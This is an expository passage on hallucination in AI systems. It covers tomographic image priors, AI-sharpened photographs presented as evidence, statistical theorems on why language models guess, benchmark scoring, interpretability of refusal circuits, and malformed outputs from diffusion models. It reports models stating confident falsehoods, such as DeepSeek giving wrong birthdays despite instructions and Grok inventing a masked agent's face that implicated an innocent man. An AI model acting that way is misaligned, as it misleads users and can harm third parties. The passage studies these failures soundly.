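Medical scans are images that people use as evidence, and in these the mathematics separates what the machine recorded from what the software filled in. In tomography, which produces images of the body's interior, a scanner does not photograph an organ directly. It collects measurements, and an algorithm computes an image from them. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, start from a standard model of the process:

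g = Hθ + n

Here θ is the list of pixel values that would correctly represent the patient, H is a matrix that describes how the scanner turns an object into measurements, n is noise, and g is the resulting set of measurements. The algorithm has to work out θ from g. Often g does not contain enough information, for instance because the MRI operators took fewer measurements to shorten the scan. Many different images then fit the same data.

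An image of only two pixels is enough to show the problem. Suppose the scanner measures only their total brightness, and the total is 10. The true values might be 2 and 8, but 5 and 5 would give the same reading, and so would 9 and 1. Any such image is the sum of two parts:

θ = θ_meas + θ_null

The measured part, θ_meas, is what the data determine, here an even split of 5 and 5. The null part, θ_null, is each pixel's difference from that split, which is −3 and +3 if the true values are 2 and 8. These differences cancel out in the total, so the scanner's reading would be the same without them. The set of all patterns that don't affect the reading is called the null space of H.

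Real scanners also register some patterns very faintly. To recover one of these, the algorithm has to scale it up, which amplifies the noise too. If a pattern registers at a hundredth of full strength, its noise is multiplied by a hundred. Bhadra and colleagues therefore set a cut-off and place every pattern below it in a "generalized" null space, along with the patterns that the scanner misses entirely.

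Something has to fill the null part, and this is the job of the prior, the algorithm's built-in expectations about what such images look like. A common method is to choose the image θ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

C_d(g, Hθ) + λ · C_p(θ)

The first term penalizes disagreement with the measurements, the second penalizes images that don't fit the prior, and λ sets the balance between them. In the two-pixel example, every pair that adds up to 10 has the same first term, so the prior alone determines the result. Older priors were simple rules written by hand, such as a preference for smooth images. Newer methods use neural networks that learn the prior from training images. If the left pixel was nearly always the brighter one in those images, the network may return 9 and 1 even when the right pixel is actually brighter. The total is still 10, so comparing the result with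 the measurements won't reveal the error.

Bhadra and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for false structure of this sort, which comes from the prior and which the measurements could not have produced. Correct structure supplied by the prior doesn't count, even though it also goes beyond the data. They are particularly concerned about patients with an abnormality that the training images did not include. In simulations, researchers can map the errors by subtracting the known true object from the reconstruction, which they can't do for a real patient. Such a map mixes errors from the prior with those caused by noise or a wrong model of the scanner, so Bhadra and colleagues propose separate maps for the measured and null parts.

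In Baker and Kanade's face enlarger, the prior had to supply the fine detail. The null space of a medical scanner is usually more complicated, and false structure in a scan can also be coarse.

A radiologist reads the reconstructed image as a record of one patient, so a false spot amounts to a claim that this patient has something there. The image may be typical of real scans and wrong only about this patient. In that respect, the error is closer to the invented meanings of PGGB than to a six-fingered hand.

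### Sharpened photographs as evidence

On 7 January 2026 an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed a woman, Renee Nicole Good, in Minneapolis. Bystanders' videos show the agent wearing a mask. Tuquero (2026) reports in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent in fatal Minneapolis shooting* that users of X uploaded images of the agent and asked its chatbot, Grok, to remove the mask. Grok produced a face. Pictures of an unmasked man spread, along with a name and appeals to help identify him and call the police. A Missouri gun shop owner who has that name and resembles the pictures said that he had never been to Minnesota and that Meta removed his Facebook account because of the speculation. Several news organisations identified a different man as the agent.

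No light from the lower half of the man's face reached the camera through the mask, so any mouth and chin would have fitted the footage equally well. In one version he was smiling. A blurred face is less extreme, because the blur keeps the coarse shapes but loses the detail that distinguishes one person from another. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR (2026) that AI enhancement tends to invent facial details, and that the result can look clear but be worthless for identifying anyone. Weston (2026) reported in *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence to enhance suspect photos* that a North Carolina sheriff ended the practice in September 2026 and took down an AI-altered image meant to help identify people connected to a break-in at a speedway.

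A picture that people use as evidence can also be malformed. Later in January 2026, thousands of people shared a sharpened frame from a real video of the shooting of Alex Pretti, also in Minneapolis. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) found that one agent in the frame had no head or hands and that a leg had merged with a gun on the ground. Presumably nobody believed that the agent really had no head, but the positions of hands and weapons mattered because officials were giving conflicting accounts of whether Pretti had been brandishing a gun.

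People can disagree about how much of a picture someone vouches for by posting it. In November 2026 a reporter for The Free Press posted a photograph from a Michigan election party as evidence that the candidate's supporters wore designer goods. Other journalists noticed that the bag and shoes had details that the real designs lack. The reporter then explained that ChatGPT had sharpened the picture, but said "the observation holds" because the woman really was wearing those brands. The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT* replied that the invented details were themselves inaccurate. The claim about the brands may well be true, but someone who posts a picture as an ordinary photograph also vouches for what the camera saw, and the reporter disclosed the sharpening only afterwards.

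### A rule for visual failures

These cases suggest that a visual failure is a false claim when someone presents the picture as showing how a particular thing, or a kind of thing, really is or was, and in doing so vouches for the faulty feature. To apply this rule, an evaluator can write the faulty feature as a sentence about that thing, as they would when extracting a claim under the framework of Liu and colleagues. If the person who presented the picture could not credibly deny having claimed this, the evaluator then checks whether the sentence is true.

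The six-fingered hands that Aithal and colleagues generated are malformed, but they are not false claims, because the researchers presented them as output from a model and not as anybody's hand. If a publisher printed one in an anatomy textbook as a normal human hand, the publisher would be falsely claiming that a normal human hand has six fingers. If the police released the same image as a photograph of a suspect's hand, they would be claiming that the suspect has six fingers, which would be true if the suspect did.

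When the viaduct clip is presented as a sample of what Sora can do, it makes a claim only about Sora. If a documentary used it as footage of the line, the second track and the bending carriage would both be false claims, because a film-maker who presents footage vouches for what was in front of the camera. If a guide to Scottish railways used the clip and labelled it as an animation, the guide's author could credibly deny having claimed that the carriages bend. The author could less easily deny having claimed that the line has a second track, since readers consult such a guide to learn what the line is like. The track would then be a false claim and the carriage only a physical violation. Sora made both errors before anyone had decided how to use the clip, so the rule can't show whether they have the same cause.

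## Why language models produce plausible falsehoods

To tell whether an invented acronym and a bending carriage have the same cause, we need to know what causes each. Some researchers have studied factual fabrications by proving theorems about what any model must do if it learns from a limited amount of text. Others have examined the inner workings of trained models to see how they produce particular false answers.

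### Why poor judgement leads to errors

Any language model can also be used to classify statements it didn't write. A statement is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that often misclassifies statements this way must also generate errors, at roughly twice the rate at which it misclassifies.

In their notation, V is the set of plausible texts that are valid, E is the set of plausible texts that are errors, and |V| and |E| are the sizes of these sets. The test of judgement, which they call "Is it valid?", mixes two sorts of text in equal parts: texts from the training distribution, which they assume to be free of errors, and errors picked at random from E. The model passes a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. The share of test items that it misjudges is err_iiv, and the theorem is

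err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the model's error rate, the probability that a text it generates is an error. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it classifies as valid and the total probability that the training distribution gives to those same texts.

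Suppose a model misjudges 10% of the test items, |V|/|E| is 1/364 and δ is 0.02. The error rate of the text it generates is then at least 2 × 0.10 − 0.003 − 0.02, or about 0.18, even though its training text contained no errors.

The proof covers the two ways the model can misjudge a text. If it accepts an error as valid, it has given that error a probability above 1/|E|. That error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The model can also reject a valid text by giving it a probability of at most 1/|E|. Suppose such texts make up 20% of the training distribution, and therefore 10% of the test. If δ is zero, the model must also put 20% of its own probability on texts at or below this threshold. Valid texts can take up very little of that 20%, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of it must go to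 errors.

An extreme case is the birthday of someone the training text never mentions. A sensible model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. Because the right date makes up half of the test, err_iiv is one half. With δ at zero, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, about the same as for a blind guess among 365 dates.

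Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the work, that some models never make errors. One could build a model that always outputs "I don't know", or one that only recites documents from its training data. Neither contradicts the theorem, because δ is large for both. The first puts all its probability on a sentence that is rare in the data, and the second puts none on the many valid texts it hasn't seen.

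The theorem is therefore informative only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Pretraining lowers a loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to text x. Suppose the texts above the threshold have a total probability of 30% under the model but make up 40% of the data. Multiplying their probabilities by a factor s slightly above one, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, would lower the loss. At s = 1 the slope of the loss is the model's total minus the data's total, so its absolute value is δ. Once training reaches a point where such small adjustments no longer lower the loss, δ is close to zero. This is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.

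The proof applies to any model fitted to a distribution, not only to those that generate one word at a time, so in principle it covers image models too. In practice, err_iiv is hard to measure because nobody can list all the plausible errors in open-ended text. The theorem is more useful for tracing errors to their causes, since statisticians have long studied why classifiers make errors.

### Facts that appear only once

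One reason is estimation error, which comes from having too little data about a subject. Birthdays follow no pattern, so learning a million of them does not help a model work out another. Similarly, other acronyms give little clue to the meaning of one such as PGGB.

Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will be asked about a fact missing from its training data. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear only once in the notebook. Turing's method gives an estimated 20% chance that the next sighting will be of a new species. Likewise, the share of training facts that appear exactly once is an estimate of how often a question will concern a missing fact. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

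The percentage is a share of mentions, not of people. In a collection of ten birthday statements, eight about Einstein and one each about two obscure people, the share is 20%, although two of the three people appear only once. The percentage also applies only if questions come up in the same proportions as in the training data. Users who asked mostly about obscure people would see a higher error rate.

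The full statement of the result subtracts some corrections:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of facts seen once, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The bound holds with probability at least 99%. With an sr of 0.20, a δ of zero and a hundred million examples, it is 0.18. With one million examples it falls to 0.08, so the simple rule of "at least 20%" is accurate only for a large training set. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to sr, so the bound could not be much higher.

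The result explains why models seldom get a country's capital wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training data. It doesn't explain why they invent books and articles. False references have been a prominent kind of fabrication, even though authors publicise their work and most titles therefore appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be approximation error, which arises when a model can't represent the right pattern well; a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

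Counting letters is a clearer case of approximation error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The rule for counting letters is simple, but the model receives text as tokens rather than individual letters.

The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" end in the same two words, so a trigram model makes the same predictions for both. If the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind" and the two openings are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

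Factual fabrications can therefore have different causes even within text. More data about a person would prevent a model from generating a false birthday for them, but it would not help a trigram model, which needs more context than the two preceding words.

### Why models go on guessing

The theorem describes a model straight after pretraining. Developers then train it further, partly to reduce falsehoods, and the mathematics doesn't rule out their success. Vempala (2025), who helped prove the theorem, says in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this later training could in principle eliminate hallucination. A model could learn to say "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise have guessed.

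Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests are a large part of why this hasn't happened. Most measure accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. A right answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Guessing is always the better choice, because some answer must have a chance of being right. Students guess for the same reason on exams that don't penalize wrong answers.

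Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and it gave no answer to the remaining 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly and gave no answer to 63.2%. By accuracy o4-mini is the better model, although it made more than three times as many errors. If each wrong answer cost a point, GPT-5-mini would be well ahead, with −4.8 points per hundred questions against −56.2. (A model that answered nothing would score zero and beat both.)

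Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests to see how common accuracy scoring is. Nine gave no credit, or almost none, for expressing uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, in which another language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might earn three or four points as an unhelpful reply, while a fair reply with some factual errors could earn five or six.

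Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and which version to release, so the scores create an incentive to guess, though its size is uncertain. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, for example, even though its frequent abstentions lower its accuracy score. Models also guess when the user has told them not to. Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for his own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

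### How often current models fabricate

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four models that were then among the most capable. They report each model's accuracy and its score when each wrong answer loses a point. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share of questions the model answered wrongly, and the rest of the questions it didn't get right are those it left unanswered.

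| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave wrong answers at nearly the same rate, but Gemini was right far more often. When Gemini didn't have the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. Claude had the lowest accuracy of the four models, but it abstained on about half of the questions it didn't get right, and it ranks second on the score that penalizes wrong answers.

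These percentages don't measure how often a chatbot's ordinary answers are false. SimpleQA questions are difficult (one asks in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president), and developers have released newer models since February. Kalai and colleagues also used default settings and did not try to test the four models under equal conditions, so small differences between the models mean little.

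### How a familiar name can trigger an answer

The statistical account predicts how often a pretrained model should be wrong, but not what happens inside a chatbot when it answers one question and declines another. To study this, researchers record the numbers a network computes between input and output, then alter some of them to see whether the output changes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable concept, and circuits, which are sets of features that influence one another.

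Researchers found a circuit, active by default, that makes the model reply that it has too little information. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the name activates features for things the model has learned about. These features suppress the circuit, and the model answers. The model doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin, so the circuit stays active and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model quite consistently said that Batkin plays chess.

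The circuit can fail without any intervention by the researchers when the model recognizes a name but has learned little else about the person. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about a less famous researcher. When the researchers weakened the features for known names enough, the model declined to answer the question about Karpathy too.

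Familiarity with a name is thus a rough proxy for having learned the fact in question. This fits with the result on facts that appear only once in the training data. If thousands of documents mention a person but at most one gives their birthday, the name would be familiar enough to suppress "I don't know", while the date would still be a guess.

Models probably develop the features for familiar names before they are trained as chatbots. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features for recognised and unrecognised athletes and films. They located these features with a tool trained only on the pretrained model, yet altering the same features changed how often the finished chatbot refused to answer. They infer that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

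Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Studies of other models also cast doubt on whether refusal is generally the default. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They gave each model a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions and compared two scores just before the first word of the reply:

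Δ = (score of the strongest word that begins an answer) − (score of the strongest word that begins an abstention)

If Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. This matched the model's actual behaviour in 97.6% of cases. Δ was lower on average for unanswerable questions, so the models did distinguish them from answerable ones to some extent. Even so, they leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

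Nguyen and colleagues then traced Δ to particular parts of each network. The parts that favour answering act in earlier layers and build up a lead, while the parts that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse it. Even when the researchers amplified the later parts a thousandfold, the models still answered most of the unanswerable questions they had answered before.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) also found a model that answers by default. Kazei put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Some concerned obscure facts that were probably in its training data, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The model got two thirds of these wrong and never declined to answer one. All 147 of its refusals were for questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly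 all of those questions mentioned a year. A recent date, rather than any sign that the model lacked the fact, seems to have triggered the refusals.

Kazei also changed the model's behaviour by pushing its internal state in a chosen direction just before it replied. Most false answers then began like refusals, but only about a third continued as refusals, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words worked equally well. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into false answers and left correct answers unchanged. The direction therefore controls how a reply begins, not which facts the model can produce.

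The default may differ between models because their developers trained them differently. Anthropic's model had been trained not to fabricate, which could have made refusal its default. In all of these studies, though, whether a model answers is at least partly separate from whether it can answer correctly.

### Right answers that the model doesn't give

A language model can give a false answer even when its network contains the right one. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested thirteen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on PopQA, a set of factual questions, such as where a person was born or who wrote a book. For each wrong answer, they checked whether they could decode the first token of the right answer from the model's middle layers. They counted the token as decodable if it scored higher there than up to eight decoys, which were the right answers to other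 questions of the same type.

They used three decoding methods on their eight main models. The simplest takes the step that normally turns the last layer into words and applies it to an earlier layer. It decoded the right token in 23% to 42% of failures, depending on the model. The other two methods did so in 33% to 43% and 27% to 31%. As a control, they trained the third method on randomly chosen "right" answers, and it still flagged 10% to 15% of failures, so part of the effect is chance. All three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures. The right answer is therefore decodable in a sizable minority of failures, but which failures those are depends on the method.

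Ruscio and Thompson next altered the final layer so that the right token had as much support as it typically has when the model answers correctly. In the eight main models, this made the right token rank first in 83% to 92% of failures, while a random change of the same size almost never did. In the five others, all from the Qwen3 family, the figure ranged from 47% in the smallest to 85% in the largest.

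Yet the full answer was correct in only 30% to 38% of the failures in the main models. An answer usually has several tokens, and the first may fit more than one name. If the right answer is San Francisco, a model that starts with "San" can still continue with "Diego". The researchers also had to know the right answer to make the change, so the method isn't a usable remedy.

The change works mainly because it supplies the right answer, whether or not the network had a trace of it. Ruscio and Thompson paired failures in which the right token was decodable with failures in which it was not, matching them on how far the right token trailed the winning one. In all eight models, the decodable failures were harder to repair. This is evidence against reading the 83% to 92% as a sign that the models nearly gave the right answer.

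Their better evidence for unused knowledge comes from changing a prompt's layout or instructions. In 18 to 45 cases per model, one version of a question produced the right answer and another did not. They copied the network's internal state from the successful version into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the layers. This ranked the right token first in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when they copied the state from a different question. The network could evidently produce the fact, but the prompt's wording affected whether enough support for it reached the final layers.

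A bias towards common words only partly explains why models choose wrong tokens. In about two thirds to four fifths of failures, the model's average state already favoured the wrong token it chose, and the tokens this state favours tend to be frequent. But when Ruscio and Thompson removed the part of the state associated with frequency, the right token came first in only 2% to 5% of failures.

### Missing and unused knowledge

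Rewording a question can also separate the two situations without access to the network's internals. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) takes a question that a model has answered wrongly and asks it again in other words, with different instructions and amounts of randomness, but without adding hints. If at least one version produces the right answer, the paper calls the error a semantic illusion. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, it calls the error a confabulation, in a narrower sense than usual, and concludes that the knowledge is probably missing or out of reach. If none does but the model expresses doubt at least once, it classes the case as uncertainty and does not count it as hallucination.

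The name "semantic illusion" comes from a well-known psychology question, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's.

Kim and colleagues tested two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on general-knowledge questions. Of the wrong answers, 62% were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. Most errors therefore concerned facts the models could sometimes produce. Under an instruction that invited the models to say "I don't know", the share of confabulations fell to 4% and that of uncertainty rose to 32%. The models could express uncertainty about most of the facts they lacked but rarely did so uninvited, as one would expect if training had rewarded guesses.

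The share of semantic illusions probably overstates how often models have knowledge they fail to use. A question gets this label if even one rewording produces a right answer, and for a typical question in this group only 13% to 17% of rewordings did. Some of those right answers will have been lucky guesses, especially where only a few answers were plausible. The label "confabulation" can miss unused knowledge, because an untried rewording might have produced a right answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit.

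The distinction does predict which errors respond to correction. Seven existing methods that rely on estimates of a model's uncertainty corrected, on average, about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information did better on confabulations, correcting about 20%. The models had not seen the rewordings when the researchers applied these methods, so the definitions alone don't account for the difference.

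The result on facts seen once therefore mainly explains errors about facts that a model never had a chance to learn. It explains little about why a model answers one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly. By Kim and colleagues' figures, such cases may be the majority, at least in models of this size.

### Whether better incentives would be enough

If models hallucinate because they guess, rewarding them for admitting uncertainty should reduce hallucination. Liu and colleagues, who define hallucination as inaccurate world modelling, object that this would leave the underlying fault in place. They imagine a software agent whose internal picture of a web page omits the "Submit" button. A well-calibrated agent would report that it was unsure how to finish the task. It would make no false claim, but it would still fail because its picture of the page would still be wrong.

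A defender of the incentive account can accept all of this, because they promise fewer false statements, not more capable models. Liu and colleagues agree that abstaining reduces false statements. The difference between the two failures also matters to users, who can press the button themselves if the agent reports that it is stuck, but may not discover that it falsely reported a payment until the bill is overdue.

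The defence is weaker when a model is confident and wrong. If the training data often repeats the false claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains, the model has no basis for doubting it, and a penalty for wrong answers will not make it abstain. Kalai and colleagues' own experiment suggests that misplaced confidence is common. When they stated in the question that each wrong answer would lose the equivalent of three or nine points, all four models in their table scored below zero, which is worse than they would have done by never answering.

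They could reply that developers had trained those models for tests that do not penalise confident wrong answers, so the training did little to make the models' confidence reliable. Stating a penalty in the question does not undo that training. To test this reply, a developer would have to penalise wrong answers throughout training and then see whether confident errors became rarer or only hesitant ones did.

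## Why image generators produce malformed objects

Image generators sometimes draw hands with six fingers, although almost every clear photograph of an open hand shows five. A shortage of examples therefore does not explain the error, as it can when a language model gets wrong a birthday that appears only once in its training text. Tests that reward guessing do not explain it either, because a diffusion model turns any starting noise into some picture and has no equivalent of "I don't know". Researchers have instead examined how the network estimates the score function, which gives the direction in which to push the pixels. Some argue that the estimates change too gradually between one realistic picture and another. Others argue that the network uses too little of the picture when it denoises each part.

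### Numbers between the peaks

The argument about gradual change goes back to Aithal and colleagues, who in 2024 described a fault they called mode interpolation. A mode is a peak in a distribution, where outputs are more common than those around them. A model interpolates between modes when it blends two realistic outputs x and y into θx + (1 − θ)y, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the proportions, and the result lies outside the distribution's support.

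They demonstrated the fault with a diffusion model that generates single numbers instead of pictures. Its training data were 50,000 numbers from three equally common bell curves, centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Nearly all of the data therefore lay within 0.15 of a whole number. The point 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the centres on either side, and the true density there is

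q(1.5) = 2 × ⅓ × 7.98 × e⁻⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁻²¹

In this formula, 7.98 is the height of one bell curve at its centre, e⁻⁵⁰ is the fall in height over ten standard deviations, and ⅓ is each curve's share of the data. The factor of 2 accounts for the equal contributions of the curves at 1 and 2. A hundred million draws from this distribution would almost certainly include nothing close to 1.5, but when Aithal and colleagues generated 100 million numbers with the trained model, some fell in the gaps between the curves. Such numbers are rare. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (Chandran.C, Anumasa and Liu, 2025) reports 250 among 100,000 samples in a similar experiment.

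For data this simple, the true score has an exact formula. At 1.49 it is about −189, which pushes a number down towards 1. At 1.51 it is about +189, which pushes a number up towards 2. The score therefore rises by almost 380 over a distance of 0.02. Aithal and colleagues plotted the network's estimates beside the true values and found that the estimates rose much more gradually.

The difference matters most at the end of the process. While there is still a lot of noise, the three peaks blur together and a value of 1.5 is perfectly reasonable. Once the noise has almost gone, a number near the middle needs a hard push to one side, and the network gives it only a weak one. The network's running estimate of the finished number has the same flaw. It should switch abruptly from 1 to 2 as the noisy number passes 1.5, but it slides through the values in between. (For numbers that end up in a gap,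 this estimate also keeps changing in the last few steps, which gives a way to detect them.)

Aithal and colleagues then ran the same denoising procedure with the true score in place of the network's estimates, and no numbers appeared in the gaps. Since nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that the stray numbers came from errors in the network's estimates rather than from the procedure. Nobody can repeat the control on photographs because nobody has a formula for their true score.

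The distance between peaks also matters. When the researchers moved the third peak from 3 to 4, far fewer numbers fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. They also trained a model on points in a plane with 25 peaks in a square grid, and stray points appeared between nearest neighbouring peaks. When they turned the grid into a diamond, the stray points still lay between nearest neighbours but no longer followed the horizontal axis, so the pattern does not come from the choice of coordinates. More training data reduced the number of stray points.

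### From numbers to shapes and hands

About 5% of the pictures generated from the dataset of triangles, squares and pentagons contained the same shape twice. Chandran.C and colleagues trained their own model on these shapes and found repeated shapes in 6% of 1,000 pictures. Interpolation cannot mean averaging pixels here, because averaging a picture with a square near the top and one with a square near the bottom would produce two grey squares, and the models drew two solid ones.

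Aithal and colleagues therefore looked for the blending inside the network. They recorded the activity in its narrowest layer, which holds the most compressed description of the picture, and plotted it in two dimensions using t-SNE. Pictures with a high square formed one group, pictures with a low square formed another, and pictures with both lay between them. This fits their explanation but is weaker evidence than the control with the true score. A t-SNE plot is better at showing which points are neighbours than how groups are arranged. A picture with both squares might also land between the groups whatever caused the second square, because it shares features with each.

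People had suggested two other explanations for malformed hands: hands are anatomically complicated, with many joints and poses, and most photographs show them small or half hidden. The model that Aithal and colleagues trained on 5,000 clear photographs of hands still drew extra fingers, so poor visibility is not necessary for the error. Their experiment does not rule out complexity, because hands are just as complicated in clear photographs.

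It also doesn't establish that interpolation produced the fingers. The explanation is plausible because the people in the photographs were opening and closing their hands, so two pictures might show one finger in different positions, and a blend of their compressed descriptions might show it in both. But the researchers infer this mainly by analogy with the second square, and because their detection method works fairly well on hands too. They compared the network's score with a true score for the numbers, but not for hands.

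Blending is not always a fault. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that other researchers have deliberately steered diffusion models towards blends of features that the training data did not contain. A face halfway between two training faces is usually another possible face. Blending causes malformed output only where nothing realistic lies between the peaks of the training distribution.

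### How much a smooth score must leak

Aithal and colleagues had observed that smooth scores and stray outputs occur together. In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the score smoother. They again used three bell curves, this time centred on 1, 1.5 and 2, and added a training penalty on large network weights. As they strengthened the penalty, the learned score became smoother and more numbers fell in the gaps between the curves. Training on less data also smoothed the score and increased the number of stray outputs.

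They also derived a lower limit on how much density a model must give to an unrealistic output:

p(x) ≥ C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

Here p(x) is the model's density at an output x outside the support, δ is the distance from x to the nearest realistic output, and C is the model's lowest density at any realistic output. S is the maximum size of the score at the edge of the realistic region. L is the maximum rate at which the score can change between outputs, so a smooth score has a small L.

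The formula comes from following the log-density along a straight line from the nearest realistic output to x. The score is the slope of the log-density. This slope is at most S at the start and at most S + Lu after a distance u, so over the full distance δ the log-density can fall by no more than Sδ + Lδ²/2. It starts at log C or higher, and the formula gives the lowest value it can have at x.

Suppose C is 1, S is 2 and δ is 0.5. If L is 4, the density at x is at least exp(−1.5), or 0.22. If L is 40, this lower bound drops to exp(−6), or 0.0025, which is about 90 times smaller.

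The definition of S in this result needs a small correction. Bhosale and colleagues define it as the largest size of the score anywhere in the neighbourhood, including at x. The log-density could then never fall faster than S, so the density in the example would be at least exp(−1), or 0.37, whatever the value of L, and smoothness would not affect this bound. Their proof uses S only at the start of the walk, and the formula works as they intend if S is defined that way.

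Even then, the formula sets only a minimum on the probability that a network with too smooth a score gives to malformed objects. A large L allows the density to fall steeply but doesn't guarantee it. The score could change sharply in the wrong places and still leave plenty of density on six-fingered hands.

The evidence from real hands is moderate. Bhosale and colleagues found that the error in the network's score correlated with the number of malformed hands with an R² of 0.44, so differences in score error account for less than half of the variation in failures. They also had to estimate the "true" score from noise they had added to the images, and their measure of score error includes every kind of error, not only excess smoothness. A training method designed to sharpen the score lowered both the error and the number of malformed hands, which is better evidence of a causal connection.

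Datasets such as pictures of playing cards and chessboards were built with rules that a program can check, so that failures could be measured without human judges. The table shows how often two kinds of diffusion model broke these rules. One denoises the pixels directly, and the other denoises a compressed version of the image. Three people checked the pictures of hands.

| Images | Examples of failures | Pixel model | Compressed-image model |
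|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Missing, extra or malformed fingers | 23% | 20% |
| Playing cards | Number of symbols doesn't match the card's value | 22% | 18% |
| Shapes | Repeated, missing or misplaced shapes | 30% | 7% |
| Chessboards | Two white kings, nine white pawns | 71% | 12% |

These percentages are rough. Another comparison in the same paper gives 11% for malformed hands from a pixel model. The rates for shapes cannot be compared directly with the 5% Aithal and colleagues found, because Bhosale and colleagues count more kinds of fault. Still, compressing the image reduced failures on chessboards by a factor of six but barely helped with hands, which suggests the failures may not all have the same cause.

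The pixel model made fewer errors with more training data. When Bhosale and colleagues trained it on a quarter of the shapes, 90% of its pictures broke the rules, compared with 57% for half the shapes and 30% for all of them. Much of the rule-breaking is therefore estimation error. Shapes follow a pattern, unlike birthdays, so extra examples also help with pictures that aren't in the training data.

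### Parts that the network draws separately

Garbled lettering is harder to picture as a blend, because a generated road sign may show crisp, complete letters that don't spell anything. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, argue that this happens because the network denoises each letter almost independently of the others. The starting noise in each part of the image is independent of the noise elsewhere. If each letter develops only from its own noise, the finished letters will also be independent of one another and will rarely form a word.

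To measure this tendency, they devised the local dependency ratio. A researcher chooses a region R of the image, such as the area of one letter, and calculates how much the network's output in R would change if each input pixel changed slightly. The ratio is

LDR = average of (Σ J² over input pixels inside R) ÷ (Σ J² over all input pixels)

Each J is the sensitivity of one output value in R to one input pixel, and the average is over many noisy images. A ratio of 1 means that the output in R depends only on pixels inside R. If R covers a quarter of the image and the output in R depends equally on every pixel, the ratio is 0.25.

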